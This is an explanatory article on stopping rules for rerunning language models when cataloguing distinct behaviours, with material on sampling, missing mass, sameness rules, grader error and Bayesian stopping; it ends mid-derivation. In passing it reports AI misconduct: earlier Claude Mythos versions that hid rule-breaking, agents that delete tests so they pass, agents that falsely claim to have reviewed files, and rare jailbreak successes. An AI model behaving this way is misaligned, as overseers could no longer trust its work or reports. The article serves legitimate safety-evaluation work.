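# How many reruns show all of an AI evaluation's distinct behaviours: stopping rules and what they assume

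## What it means for a set of behaviours to be stable

A stopping rule sets when an evaluator can stop rerunning a language model on one prompt and treat the list of behaviours seen so far as complete. Evaluators need such a rule because a model can refuse a prompt the first time and answer it fully the second, even under the same settings. A *run* is one execution of the model on one prompt under stated settings, which produces one output. A *behaviour* is a class of outputs that the evaluator counts as the same outcome, such as all refusals, regardless of wording. When reruns stop adding behaviours to the list, people tend to call it stable. "Stable" can refer to at least five different claims, some of which need a thousand times as many runs as others.

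*Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how practitioners compare model outputs, describes a participant who recruited her husband and a graduate student to send prompts to ChatGPT by hand hundreds of times so that rare replies would show up. Whether hundreds of runs were enough depends on how rare those replies were and what she wanted to conclude from the replies they collected.

### How one prompt yields several behaviours

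A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words, where the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each draw changes the context for the next one, so a single early token can change the whole reply. For example, the model will probably refuse a request if its reply starts with "I can't" and comply if it starts with "Sure".

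The randomness comes from the draw. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a study of language models that help prove hardware designs correct, points out that the network itself is a deterministic function.

*Temperature* is a number that divides the logits before softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" to 0.02, and a temperature of 0.1 raises "all" to 0.95. Jurafsky and Martin print the probability of "that" at 0.1 as 0, but the formula gives about 4 in 100 million. Softmax never yields an exact zero, so a lower temperature makes rare wordings rarer without removing them. Some other settings do remove them, by cutting off the least likely tokens before the draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

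A *seed* is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and so fixes its random draws. Cohere, which sells access to its models, tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, though model updates may change them. In practice, replies with the same seed can differ. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows five replies to one request, all generated with seed 123 and temperature 0, and four different texts appear among them. Even so, an evaluator who reuses a seed may collect near-copies instead of fresh draws.

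Provider defaults also affect how much reruns vary. The experiments in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent no temperature or seed, so the providers' defaults applied. GPT-5.6 Sol returned byte-identical final replies in 23.3% of pairs from the same experimental condition, GPT-5 mini in 6.9%, and every other model in under 0.7%.

Reruns often differ only in wording, but sometimes the behaviour changes too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant replies. Those 20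 runs mix four temperatures, so they do not come from a single distribution. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed varying, 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts still changed label within five runs. Some prompts changed label even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes partly to floating-point arithmetic on the GPUs and partly to noise in the labelling.

### Trials, independence and the unseen share

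For any given behaviour, each run is a *Bernoulli trial*, a random experiment with two outcomes, because the run either shows the behaviour or does not. Runs are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) when every run draws from the same distribution and no run affects another. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so a behaviour that appears in each run with probability p is absent from all n i.i.d. runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

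Suppose a borderline request has four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| Behaviour | Probability | Chance of missing it in 10 runs | Chance of missing it in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.000006 | practically 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.0000000002 |
| Clarifying question | 0.09 | 0.389 | 0.00008 |
| Full compliance | 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.366 |

Ten runs will almost certainly include a refusal, but the chance that they include all four behaviours is less than 5%. With 100 runs, that chance rises to 63%, and if a behaviour is still missing, it is almost certainly full compliance, presumably the one the evaluator was worried about. It takes 299 runs to bring the chance of missing full compliance under 5%.

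The *observed set* is the set of K distinct behaviours seen so far. The *unseen share*, which statisticians call the missing mass, is the total probability of all behaviours outside that set. If ten runs have produced only refusals and partial answers, K is 2 and the unseen share is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, which is also the chance that the next independent run shows a new behaviour.

An evaluator can therefore score each run a second way, with a 1 if it shows a behaviour not yet in the observed set and a 0 otherwise. The Bernoulli stopping rule uses these new-behaviour trials. The probability that a trial scores 1 is the unseen share at that moment. This share drops whenever a new behaviour appears, so the probability is not fixed across trials, even when the runs are i.i.d. The evaluator also does not know the unseen share, because it depends on the probabilities of behaviours that nobody has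 seen.

### Five claims under one word

The next table gives the number of runs each sense of "stable" would require in the four-behaviour example if the experimenter knew the probabilities and fixed the number of runs beforehand.

| Claim | Version applied to the example | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The next run is unlikely to be new | Chance of novelty, averaged over possible samples, below 0.5% | 72 |
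| The unseen share is below a tolerance | Unseen share below 0.5%, with 95% probability | 299 |
| The observed set holds every behaviour above a given probability | All behaviours at 5% or more, with 95% probability | 32 |
| The estimated frequencies have settled | Relative standard error of 5% for the rarest behaviour | 39,600 |
| Nothing at all remains unseen | No version, unless the evaluator knows that there are only four | none |

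For a sample already in hand, the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is the same as the unseen share. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines the missing mass this way, as the probability that a new draw was not in the given sample. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), which studies repeated queries to a language model, defines it as an average over all the samples that the queries might have produced. In the example, that average is 0.37% after 100 runs, but about 63% of samples have missed nothing, and nearly all the others have missed full compliance and so have an unseen share of 1%. A rule that controls only the average can therefore leave more than a third of its users with an unseen share almost three times the figure they were given.

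Noorani and colleagues also prove that each further run lowers the average by less. In the example, the first run lowers it by 54 percentage points and the hundredth by less than 0.004. Even when the next run is unlikely to show a new behaviour, a long series of runs can be very likely to show one. With an unseen share of 0.5%, the chance that 1,000 further runs show at least one new behaviour is above 99%.

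An unseen share of 1% may be one behaviour that happens once in 100 runs, or a thousand behaviours that each happen once in 100,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using the *maximum unseen probability*, which is the probability of the most common behaviour not yet observed. It is 1% in the first case and 0.001% in the second. The maximum can't exceed the unseen share, so a small share guarantees a small maximum, but the share can be large even when the maximum is small. An evaluator concerned about missing a moderately common failure can therefore use the maximum and ignore rarer behaviours, while one who considers any surprise serious needs the share.

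The table's figure of 32 runs assumes that the probabilities are known. If they are unknown, the number of runs needed can still be bounded, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so at most 20 behaviours can have a probability of 5% or more. Each of these has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of not appearing in n runs, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 20 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at 117 runs. This argument requires each run to show exactly one behaviour. Colombi and colleagues study samples in which one unit can show many categories at once, as a patient can carry many mutations. They prove that in this setting, no useful bound chosen before seeing the data can hold when the number of categories has no limit.

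Frequencies have settled when the estimates for behaviours already on the list are precise. The relative standard error of an estimated frequency, which is the typical error as a fraction of the true value, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the behaviour appeared. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million replies from a small model to each of 20 prompts so that a behaviour with probability 1 in 100,000 would appear about 500 times, enough to keep that error below 5%. The frequencies of common behaviours settle after far fewer runs. After 1,000 runs, an estimate of the 70% refusal rate will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, while a behaviour with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not having appeared.

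A flat curve is poor evidence that a list of behaviours is complete. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples for each prompt and temperature, and found that failure-rate estimates began near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of samples. Those estimates reflect only the failures that occurred, so their levelling off doesn't rule out kinds of failure that never appeared in the samples.

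### Why no sample shows that nothing remains

Any procedure that examines 1,000 runs and declares the list of behaviours complete 95% of the time for the model with four behaviours will wrongly do so at least 94% of the time for a slightly altered model. In the altered model, a fifth behaviour has a probability of 1 in 100,000, taken from the probability of refusals. The fifth behaviour does not appear in 99% of samples, and the draws from the two models can be paired so that their records are identical in all those cases. The procedure uses only the record, so it cannot distinguish the two models when their records match. Increasing the sample to a million runs does not solve the problem, because the fifth behaviour can have a probability of 1 in 100 million.

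Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, prove a general version of this for the species problem, which is to infer the number of species from a sample. Confidence intervals for the number of classes have to be one-sided, because the data can support a lower limit but an upper limit at the stated confidence level will often be infinite. In one of their cases, 2,586 gene fragments came from 1,825 genes. The method gave a conservative lower limit of 1.4 to 1 on the odds that a gene had escaped detection, and could give no upper limit. They quote the statistician I. J. Good, who thought there was nearly always a good chance of "a very large number of extremely rare species".

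Outside assumptions can justify the claim that a set of observed behaviours is complete. Larsen's labelling scheme had three labels, so once a prompt had produced all three, no others could appear. Knowing that every behaviour has at least some minimum probability would also be enough. Evaluators looking for behaviours they have not thought of have neither a closed list nor a known minimum. With plain sampling, completeness is usually false as well as unprovable, because softmax gives every token some probability. Ignoring rounding, any reply the model could spell out therefore has a probability above zero unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens.

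The number of samples limits how rare a behaviour can be and still be likely to appear. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives the working rule that with n samples per problem, any success rate below 1/n will likely look like 0. This is slightly too strong for rates just below 1/n. At a rate of exactly 1/n, the chance of seeing no successes is about 37%, and it exceeds one half only when the rate falls below roughly 0.69/n.

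### Rare behaviours at the scale of use

A behaviour with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, but it should occur about 100 times in a million uses of the same prompt under the same settings. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the same argument that gave 117 above, about 122,000 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing *every* behaviour at least that common.

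Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this mismatch across whole evaluations, where test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries but deployed models answer billions a day. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled output shows a given behaviour. They found many queries where this probability was below 1% but above zero, including jailbreak attempts that the model usually refused. To estimate the risk in a larger deployment, they extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. When they forecast from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method makes an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, and it covers only behaviours that the evaluator has already named.

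Developers do encounter behaviours this rare. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report that accompanies the model) describes earlier versions that broke a rule and then hid having done so. Monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from the company's coding tool, and none for the final version. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 runs. Anthropic also reports a problem that more reruns would not solve, which is that it struggled to imitate, in its automated audits, the long sessions on networked computers in which the severe incidents had happened.

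Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made a more limited claim in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They regenerated replies to real ChatGPT conversations with models awaiting release, and for GPT-5.4 they preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. An audit of conversations after the release found none. The hypothesis covers all new kinds of misaligned behaviour above a stated rate, across many prompts, and testing it depends on the audit recognising a new behaviour when one appears. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

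## Deciding when two runs show the same behaviour

To count distinct behaviours, evaluators first need a *sameness rule* for deciding whether two outputs show the same behaviour. A strict rule might require identical text, while a loose one might count all refusals as the same behaviour. One set of outputs can contain 80 behaviours under a strict rule and only one under a loose rule.

### One experiment, four counts

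Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, writing 1,000 tokens each time. Because the load on the server varied, the model produced 80 distinct texts instead of one, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

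The table applies four sameness rules to these outputs. The first compares whole texts, and the other three look only at the birthplace.

| Rule | What it merges | What it splits | Cost for 200 runs | Behaviours among the 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Exact copies | Every change of wording | Almost nothing | 80 |
| Identical answer or action | Everything outside the chosen field | Different forms of one answer | Writing a parser | 2 |
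| Same meaning, by two-way entailment | Paraphrases | Answers that differ in detail | Up to 19,900 comparisons of pairs | 2 |
| Grader with a codebook | Everything within a category | Only what the codebook distinguishes | 200 gradings | 1 |

The third row gives 2 because the two answers differ in meaning. Queens is a borough of New York City, so anyone born in Queens was born in New York City, but someone born in New York City may have been born in another borough. The codebook in the last row classifies answers only by whether the birthplace is correct, and both answers are.

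Suppose the difference between the two birthplaces matters to the evaluator. The rarer one appeared in 0.8% of the texts, so if runs are i.i.d. with that probability, the chance of missing it in 100 runs is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 373 runs. That figure is uncertain because only eight texts contained the rarer birthplace. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 0.35% to 1.6%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 190 to about 870. Under the codebook, there is only one behaviour, so a single run is enough to show it.

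### Comparing texts and answers

Comparing texts character by character is quick and requires no judgement, but it's of little use for long replies. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, two runs matched less than 0.7% of the time for most models. Even at 0.7%, the tenth run would have at most about a 6% chance of matching any of the first nine. Nearly every run would therefore count as a new behaviour, and the count would show only that the model can phrase things in many ways.

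Often only one part of the output matters, such as a number, a verdict or the command that an agent runs. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) studied software that acts on a model's answer, and compared only the field that the software uses. For numbers, the comparison strips units and thousands separators and allows a relative difference of one in a million. For short text, it ignores capitals, punctuation and articles and then requires an exact match, so "Yale" and "Yale University" would still count as different answers.

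This approach ignores everything outside the field. Two agents may both report that the tests pass, one because it fixed the bug and the other because it deleted the tests. An evaluator who compares only the final reports will count these as the same behaviour. Some outputs also have no readable answer, including 0.18% of the main answers in Chejarla's experiments, even after the model had a chance to restate them. A few hundred runs may well include such an output, so the evaluator has to decide whether it counts as a behaviour.

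A sameness rule should also be *transitive*, which means that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Chejarla's rule for dates isn't transitive because a missing month or day matches anything. "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, but those two dates don't match each other. The usual procedure compares each new output with the first member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches. The three answers therefore form one group if "2000" comes first but two if it comes last, so K depends on the order of the runs. None of Chejarla's tasks used dates, but a grader that makes mistakes can cause the same problem with any kind of answer.

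### Comparing meanings

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treated two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. They tested this with a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, and grouped two answers only if the model found entailment in both directions. They gave the model the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means "The capital of France is Paris."

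In the worst case, this method compares every run with every other. For 200 runs, that is 19,900 pairs, each checked in both directions. Because sameness of meaning is transitive, each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group, which means at most 1,000 pairs if there are five groups. The amount of computation can still affect quality. With 297,463 pairs to compare, Chejarla found the larger entailment model too slow and used a smaller one. In a random sample of 200 pairs that the smaller model had merged, 16 were clearly wrong, including one that matched "kiwano", a spiny melon, with "kiwi".

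Kuhn and colleagues checked their method against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Later measurements show how often such methods split answers that mean the same. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, had a person group 100 answers to each of 131 questions. For some questions, the person judged that all 100 answers meant the same. On those questions, an entailment model wrongly separated about 11% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini about 20%. If each stray answer formed its own group, that would be roughly 6 and 10 strays per 100 answers.

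An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that entailment grouping was 94% accurate. Most errors put answers that conveyed the same lack of information, often wordy refusals, into separate groups. This is a problem for safety evaluations, where refusal is often the most common behaviour.

Entailment works best on single sentences. Two biographies of 1,000 tokens will rarely entail each other, because each is likely to contain some fact that the other leaves out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by breaking biographies into separate factual claims and testing each one. Even with short answers, their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups when the question was when a television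 service launched. They thought the difference probably didn't matter there, but it would matter for a question about a deadline.

For code, the usual error is the opposite one, grouping together programs that behave differently. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that entailment put all the replies to a prompt in one group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts. Grouping programs by what they do gave a much wider spread of group counts. An evaluator who relied on entailment would have concluded that most of those prompts produced a single behaviour.

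### Grading with a codebook

A codebook is a written list of categories with instructions for assigning outputs to them. A person or a model grades each run once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of runs. The evaluator can draw distinctions that matter to the evaluation, such as whether a reply gives usable instructions. However, a closed list has no category for behaviours the evaluator didn't anticipate. Adding an "other" category only partly solves this, because once one unexpected behaviour has been assigned to it, every later one counts as already seen, even if it is different. Someone therefore has to read and sort every output in "other".

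When the grader is a language model, its verdicts can vary too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files and recorded which files they opened. For reviews that had missed some files, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed to have read everything. It graded each of these 774 reviews eight times. The verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the reviews, and individual verdicts differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether an agent had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap.

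Graders that choose the better of two answers can be much less consistent. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 twice at temperature 0 on the same 500 pairs of answers, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 pairs ten times each, also at temperature 0, and found an average flip rate of 6.4%. Forty of the pairs never flipped, and the other 10 had a flip rate of about 32%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in a grader that gives probabilities. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once in five passes, all on items it had given a probability near one half. A grader's average error rate therefore seems to be a poor guide to its error rate on any one prompt, which may be close to zero when the outputs fall clearly within a category and many times the average when they fall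 near a boundary.

All of these figures measure consistency, and a grader can be consistently wrong. They also come from evaluations where the total matters most, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in a total. In Yorke's experiment, a fifth of the outcomes changed, but the total score moved by only about one point. Errors don't cancel in a list of behaviours, because later correct gradings don't remove a spurious behaviour once it is on the list.

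### What grading errors do to the count

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways grouping can fail. A *false split* separates outputs that show the same behaviour, and a *false merge* groups together outputs that show different behaviours.

Suppose a model's only behaviour is refusing, and the grader has a 2% chance of labelling each refusal after the first as a new behaviour. Suppose also that each mistake adds a separate entry to the list of behaviours. In 200 runs there are 199 chances for a mistake, so the expected number of spurious behaviours is 199 × 0.02, or about 4.

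| Runs | True behaviours | Average number on the list | Chance of at least one spurious behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 63% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 21 | over 99.9% |

Each spurious behaviour is a singleton, meaning it appears exactly once. The unseen share has been zero since the first run, but 2% of runs are still recorded as showing a new behaviour, however long the evaluator continues. A rule that stops only when the chance of a new behaviour is below 1% should never stop, except by luck. A rule that requires 299 runs in a row with nothing new will eventually stop, but after about 21,000 runs on average, when 300 would have been enough with a perfect grader.

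If every mistake instead puts the refusal in the same wrong category, as could happen with a codebook, the list gains only one spurious behaviour. It turns up about four times in 200 runs, just as a real behaviour with a probability of 2% would. The rule can then stop at a reasonable point even though the list is wrong.

Grading each output three times and taking the majority verdict can reduce false splits. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the false-split rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the expected number of spurious behaviours in 200 runs falls from 4 to 0.24. But if the 2% arises because 4% of the outputs are borderline and the grader effectively tosses a coin for each, the majority verdict on those outputs is equally random and the rate stays at 2%. Real graders are probably somewhere in between. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 gradings on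 average to match the verdict of 50 gradings with 95% probability. Grading every run 11 times could easily cost more than the runs. It's cheaper to repeat the grading only when an output looks new, and to have a person read those outputs too.

Ecologists have the same problem with DNA. Sequencing errors look like species that occur only once, which Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, call "spurious singletons". They estimate the true number of singletons from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times, which they assume are reliable. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, applied this correction by removing the surplus singletons at random. This is reasonable for estimating diversity, but it would be a bad idea for an evaluator who wants a list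 of the behaviours, because it might remove the only real case of a dangerous one. A single prompt may also produce too few behaviours for the estimate to work.

False merges instead make a rule stop too early. In the earlier four-behaviour example, 299 runs gave a 95% chance of seeing full compliance, assuming a perfect grader. If the grader mistakes half of the fully compliant replies for partial answers, the recorded rate of full compliance falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the evaluator needs 598 runs for the same chance. If the grader makes this mistake every time, full compliance will never be recorded, however many runs the evaluator does.

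False merges are also harder to notice. A false split creates a new entry, which someone is likely to look at, while a falsely merged output joins a large group that nobody reads. An evaluator can catch some false merges by reading a random sample from each group, as Chejarla did with the 200 merged pairs. But if 1% of the outputs in a group don't belong there, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

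### Why the rule has to come first

An evaluator who chooses the sameness rule after reading the outputs can get almost any number of behaviours. For the 1,000 texts about Feynman, they could easily defend 80, 2 or 1. Even an evaluator acting in good faith, who sees a slightly odd refusal after 140 runs with nothing new, has a strong incentive to count it as the same as earlier refusals.

Explaining away new behaviours as variations on old ones can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose the unseen share is 2% and the evaluator plans to stop after 149 runs in a row with nothing new. The chance that the next 149 runs contain nothing new is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5%. If the evaluator explains away half of the new behaviours, the chance of an apparently clean series rises to 0.99¹⁴⁹, or about 22%, but the evaluator still reports 5%.

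The mathematics also requires fixed definitions, because a behaviour has a fixed probability only if the set of outputs that count as that behaviour is fixed. If the evaluator changes the definitions in response to the outputs, the total probability of unseen behaviours has no single value to estimate, and whether a run counts as showing a new behaviour depends partly on how willing the evaluator is to keep drawing distinctions.

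It's hard to write a good codebook without seeing any outputs, so evaluators can read some from a pilot, write the codebook, and then restart the count with fresh runs. Smyth and colleagues similarly recorded a description of each defect they had planted in the files, and the lines needed to identify it, before they ran any agents. The codebook can still grow during the main runs if evaluators include a rule from the start that any output fitting no category counts as new. They shouldn't widen a category to include an output that has already counted as new.

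Sometimes a rule works so badly that it has to be changed. A new rule can reverse old verdicts, so Chejarla recommends storing every raw output with the version of the rule used to grade it, and reviewing any reversals openly. Regrading the old runs gives a consistent list of behaviours, but a rule adjusted to fit those runs will probably fit them better than it fits future ones. A stopping guarantee therefore needs fresh runs, all graded under the new rule.

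## The Bernoulli stopping rule, step by step

The Bernoulli stopping rule comes from research on networks, which are sets of points (nodes) with links between some of them. *Community detection* algorithms divide the nodes into groups that have more links inside them than to the rest of the network. Many of these algorithms make random choices, so running one twice on the same network can give different divisions, called *partitions*.

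Morea and De Stefano (2024), in *Beyond One Solution*, asked how many runs it takes for the set of distinct partitions to become stable, meaning that one more run is unlikely to add to it. They tried two algorithms on a network of organisations that take part in EU-funded research. Infomap found 4 partitions, the most common with a probability of about 85%, and no new ones after about 50 runs. Louvain found 46, none with a probability above 25%. A fixed number of runs that is enough for Infomap could therefore be far too small for Louvain.

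To apply the rule to a language model, an evaluator replaces the network with a prompt, the algorithm with the model, and partitions with behaviours. Partitions are easier to compare than behaviours, because two partitions are the same exactly when they group the same nodes together. Network researchers can therefore apply the rule without the grading errors that affect evaluations of language models.

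The rule has three versions, from October 2024, October 2025 and March 2026. The 2024 and 2026 versions estimate the chance that a run shows something new. The 2025 version uses a different model, which has a serious flaw.

### Estimating the novelty rate

The 2024 and 2026 rules assume that every new-behaviour trial has the same unknown probability p of scoring 1. This probability is the *novelty rate*.

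The *Beta distribution* describes beliefs about an unknown probability. It has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). Both rules start from Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so every novelty rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first run. If K of the first n runs were new, the likelihood of that record is proportional to pᴷ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᴷ. Multiplying the starting density by this likelihood gives the updated belief, or *posterior*:

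p | data ~ Beta(1 + K, 1 + n − K), with mean (K + 1)/(n + 2)

Each new behaviour adds 1 to the first parameter, and each repeat adds 1 to the second. Suppose a model refuses twice, gives a partial answer on the third run, and then shows nothing new.

| Run | Output | Score | K | Posterior | Expected novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Refusal | 0 | 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 |
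| 3 | Partial answer | 1 | 2 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 |
| 4 | Refusal | 0 | 2 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.50 |
| 10 | Refusal | 0 | 2 | Beta(3, 9) | 0.25 |
| 50 | Refusal | 0 | 2 | Beta(3, 49) | 0.06 |

The flat prior, which Morea and De Stefano call non-informative, is fairly pessimistic because, before any runs, it gives only a 5% chance that the novelty rate is below 5%. An evaluator could start from a more optimistic prior and stop sooner, but the conclusion would then depend more on the prior.

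### The 2024 rule and an error in its formula

The 2024 rule stops when p_stable, the estimated probability that the next run will show nothing new, exceeds a threshold, or when the number of runs reaches a preset maximum. In the notation used here, Morea and De Stefano give the formula

p_stable = 1 − mean of Beta(n + 2, n − K + 2)

This can't be right. The mean of that distribution is (n + 2)/(2n − K + 4), so

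p_stable = (n − K + 2)/(2n − K + 4)

Twice the numerator is 2n − 2K + 4, which is K less than the denominator. At least one behaviour has appeared by the end of the first run, so K is at least 1 and p_stable is always below one half. After 1,000 identical runs it is 0.4998. With any threshold of one half or more, the rule never stops before the maximum number of runs.

The mistake is probably in the first parameter, which should count only the runs that were new but has the total number of runs instead. Replacing that n with K gives Beta(K + 2, n − K + 2), which is the posterior for a Beta(2, 2) prior. The algorithm printed beside the formula starts from Beta(1, 1), for which the standard update gives

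p_stable = 1 − (K + 1)/(n + 2) = (n − K + 1)/(n + 2)

After 1,000 identical runs, this value is 0.998. With a threshold of 0.95, the corrected rule stops after 39 runs if they all showed the same behaviour, after 59 if they showed two behaviours, and after 99 if they showed four.

Even the corrected rule is weak, because it uses only the posterior mean. After 39 identical runs, the expected novelty rate is just under 5%, but the posterior probability that the rate is below 5% is only about 60%.

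### The 2026 rule

Morea (2026), in *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, keeps the model and replaces the stopping condition. The search stops when two things are true:

- Pr(p < τ) ≥ α, where τ is the tolerated novelty rate and α is the required confidence.
- The credible interval for p, which is a range that holds p with a stated posterior probability, is no wider than a limit ω.

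Morea gives no values for τ, α or ω, so anyone using the rule has to choose them. With τ = 0.05 and α = 0.95, the first condition requires a 95% posterior probability that the novelty rate is below 5%.

The number of runs this takes follows from a link between the Beta and binomial distributions. For the posterior Beta(1 + K, 1 + n − K), Pr(p < τ) equals the chance of getting more than K heads in n + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability τ. The rule can therefore stop once the chance of K heads or fewer is at most 5%. With one behaviour and 92 runs, that chance is

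0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.04998

With 91 runs it is 0.052, so the evaluator stops at 92. The next table leaves out the width condition and gives the first run at which each rule allows a stop, for different numbers of behaviours found by then. The last column shows an older rule from research on optimisation.

| Behaviours found | 2024 rule, corrected, threshold 0.95 | 2026 rule, τ = 5% | 2026 rule, τ = 1% | Older rule for minima |
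|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 92 | 472 | 7 |
| 2 | 59 | 123 | 627 | 16 |
| 4 | 99 | 180 | 912 | 46 |
| 10 | 219 | 335 | 1,692 | 232 |

The rule needs this many runs partly because it scores the first one. The first run always shows a new behaviour, so it carries no information about the novelty rate. Leaving it out of the update lowers the 5% figures for one, two and four behaviours from 92, 123 and 180 runs to 59, 93 and 153.

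The width condition may have no effect. When the 2026 rule stops at τ = 5% with one, two or four behaviours, the central 95% credible interval is between 0.047 and 0.056 wide, so an ω of 0.06 or more does not change when it stops. If ω is much smaller, the width condition determines the number of runs instead of the first condition. With ω = 0.01, an evaluator who has seen only one behaviour needs about 530 runs, even though the stated tolerance is still 5%.

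In the earlier four-behaviour example, refusals had a probability of 70%, partial answers 20%, clarifying questions 9% and full compliance 1%. By run 152, the three common behaviours will almost certainly have appeared. The chance that full compliance hasn't is 0.99¹⁵², or about 22%, and in that case the rule stops at run 152 with three behaviours and the evaluator misses full compliance. The rule has still worked as designed, because the evaluator accepted an unseen share of 5% and full compliance makes up only 1%. If full compliance has appeared by run 152, the rule continues to run 180. An evaluator for whom missing a behaviour this rare is unacceptable needs a lower tolerance. With τ = 1%, stopping with only three behaviours takes 772 runs, and the chance of missing full compliance falls to about 0.04%.

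### The older rule for minima

The question of when to stop is much older than community detection. To find the lowest point of a complicated function, researchers often start searches from many random points. Each search ends in a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it, and nobody knows in advance how many there are. In *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (1987), Boender and Rinnooy Kan treated the minima found as a sample from a distribution with an unknown number of categories, and derived a posterior distribution for the total number of minima, including those that no search had reached.

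*Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020), a study of where small atoms can sit inside a crystal, gives a stopping rule of this kind. If n searches have found K minima, the estimated total is K(n − 1)/(n − K − 2), and the usual practice is to stop when this exceeds K by only 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives

n = 2K² + 3K + 2

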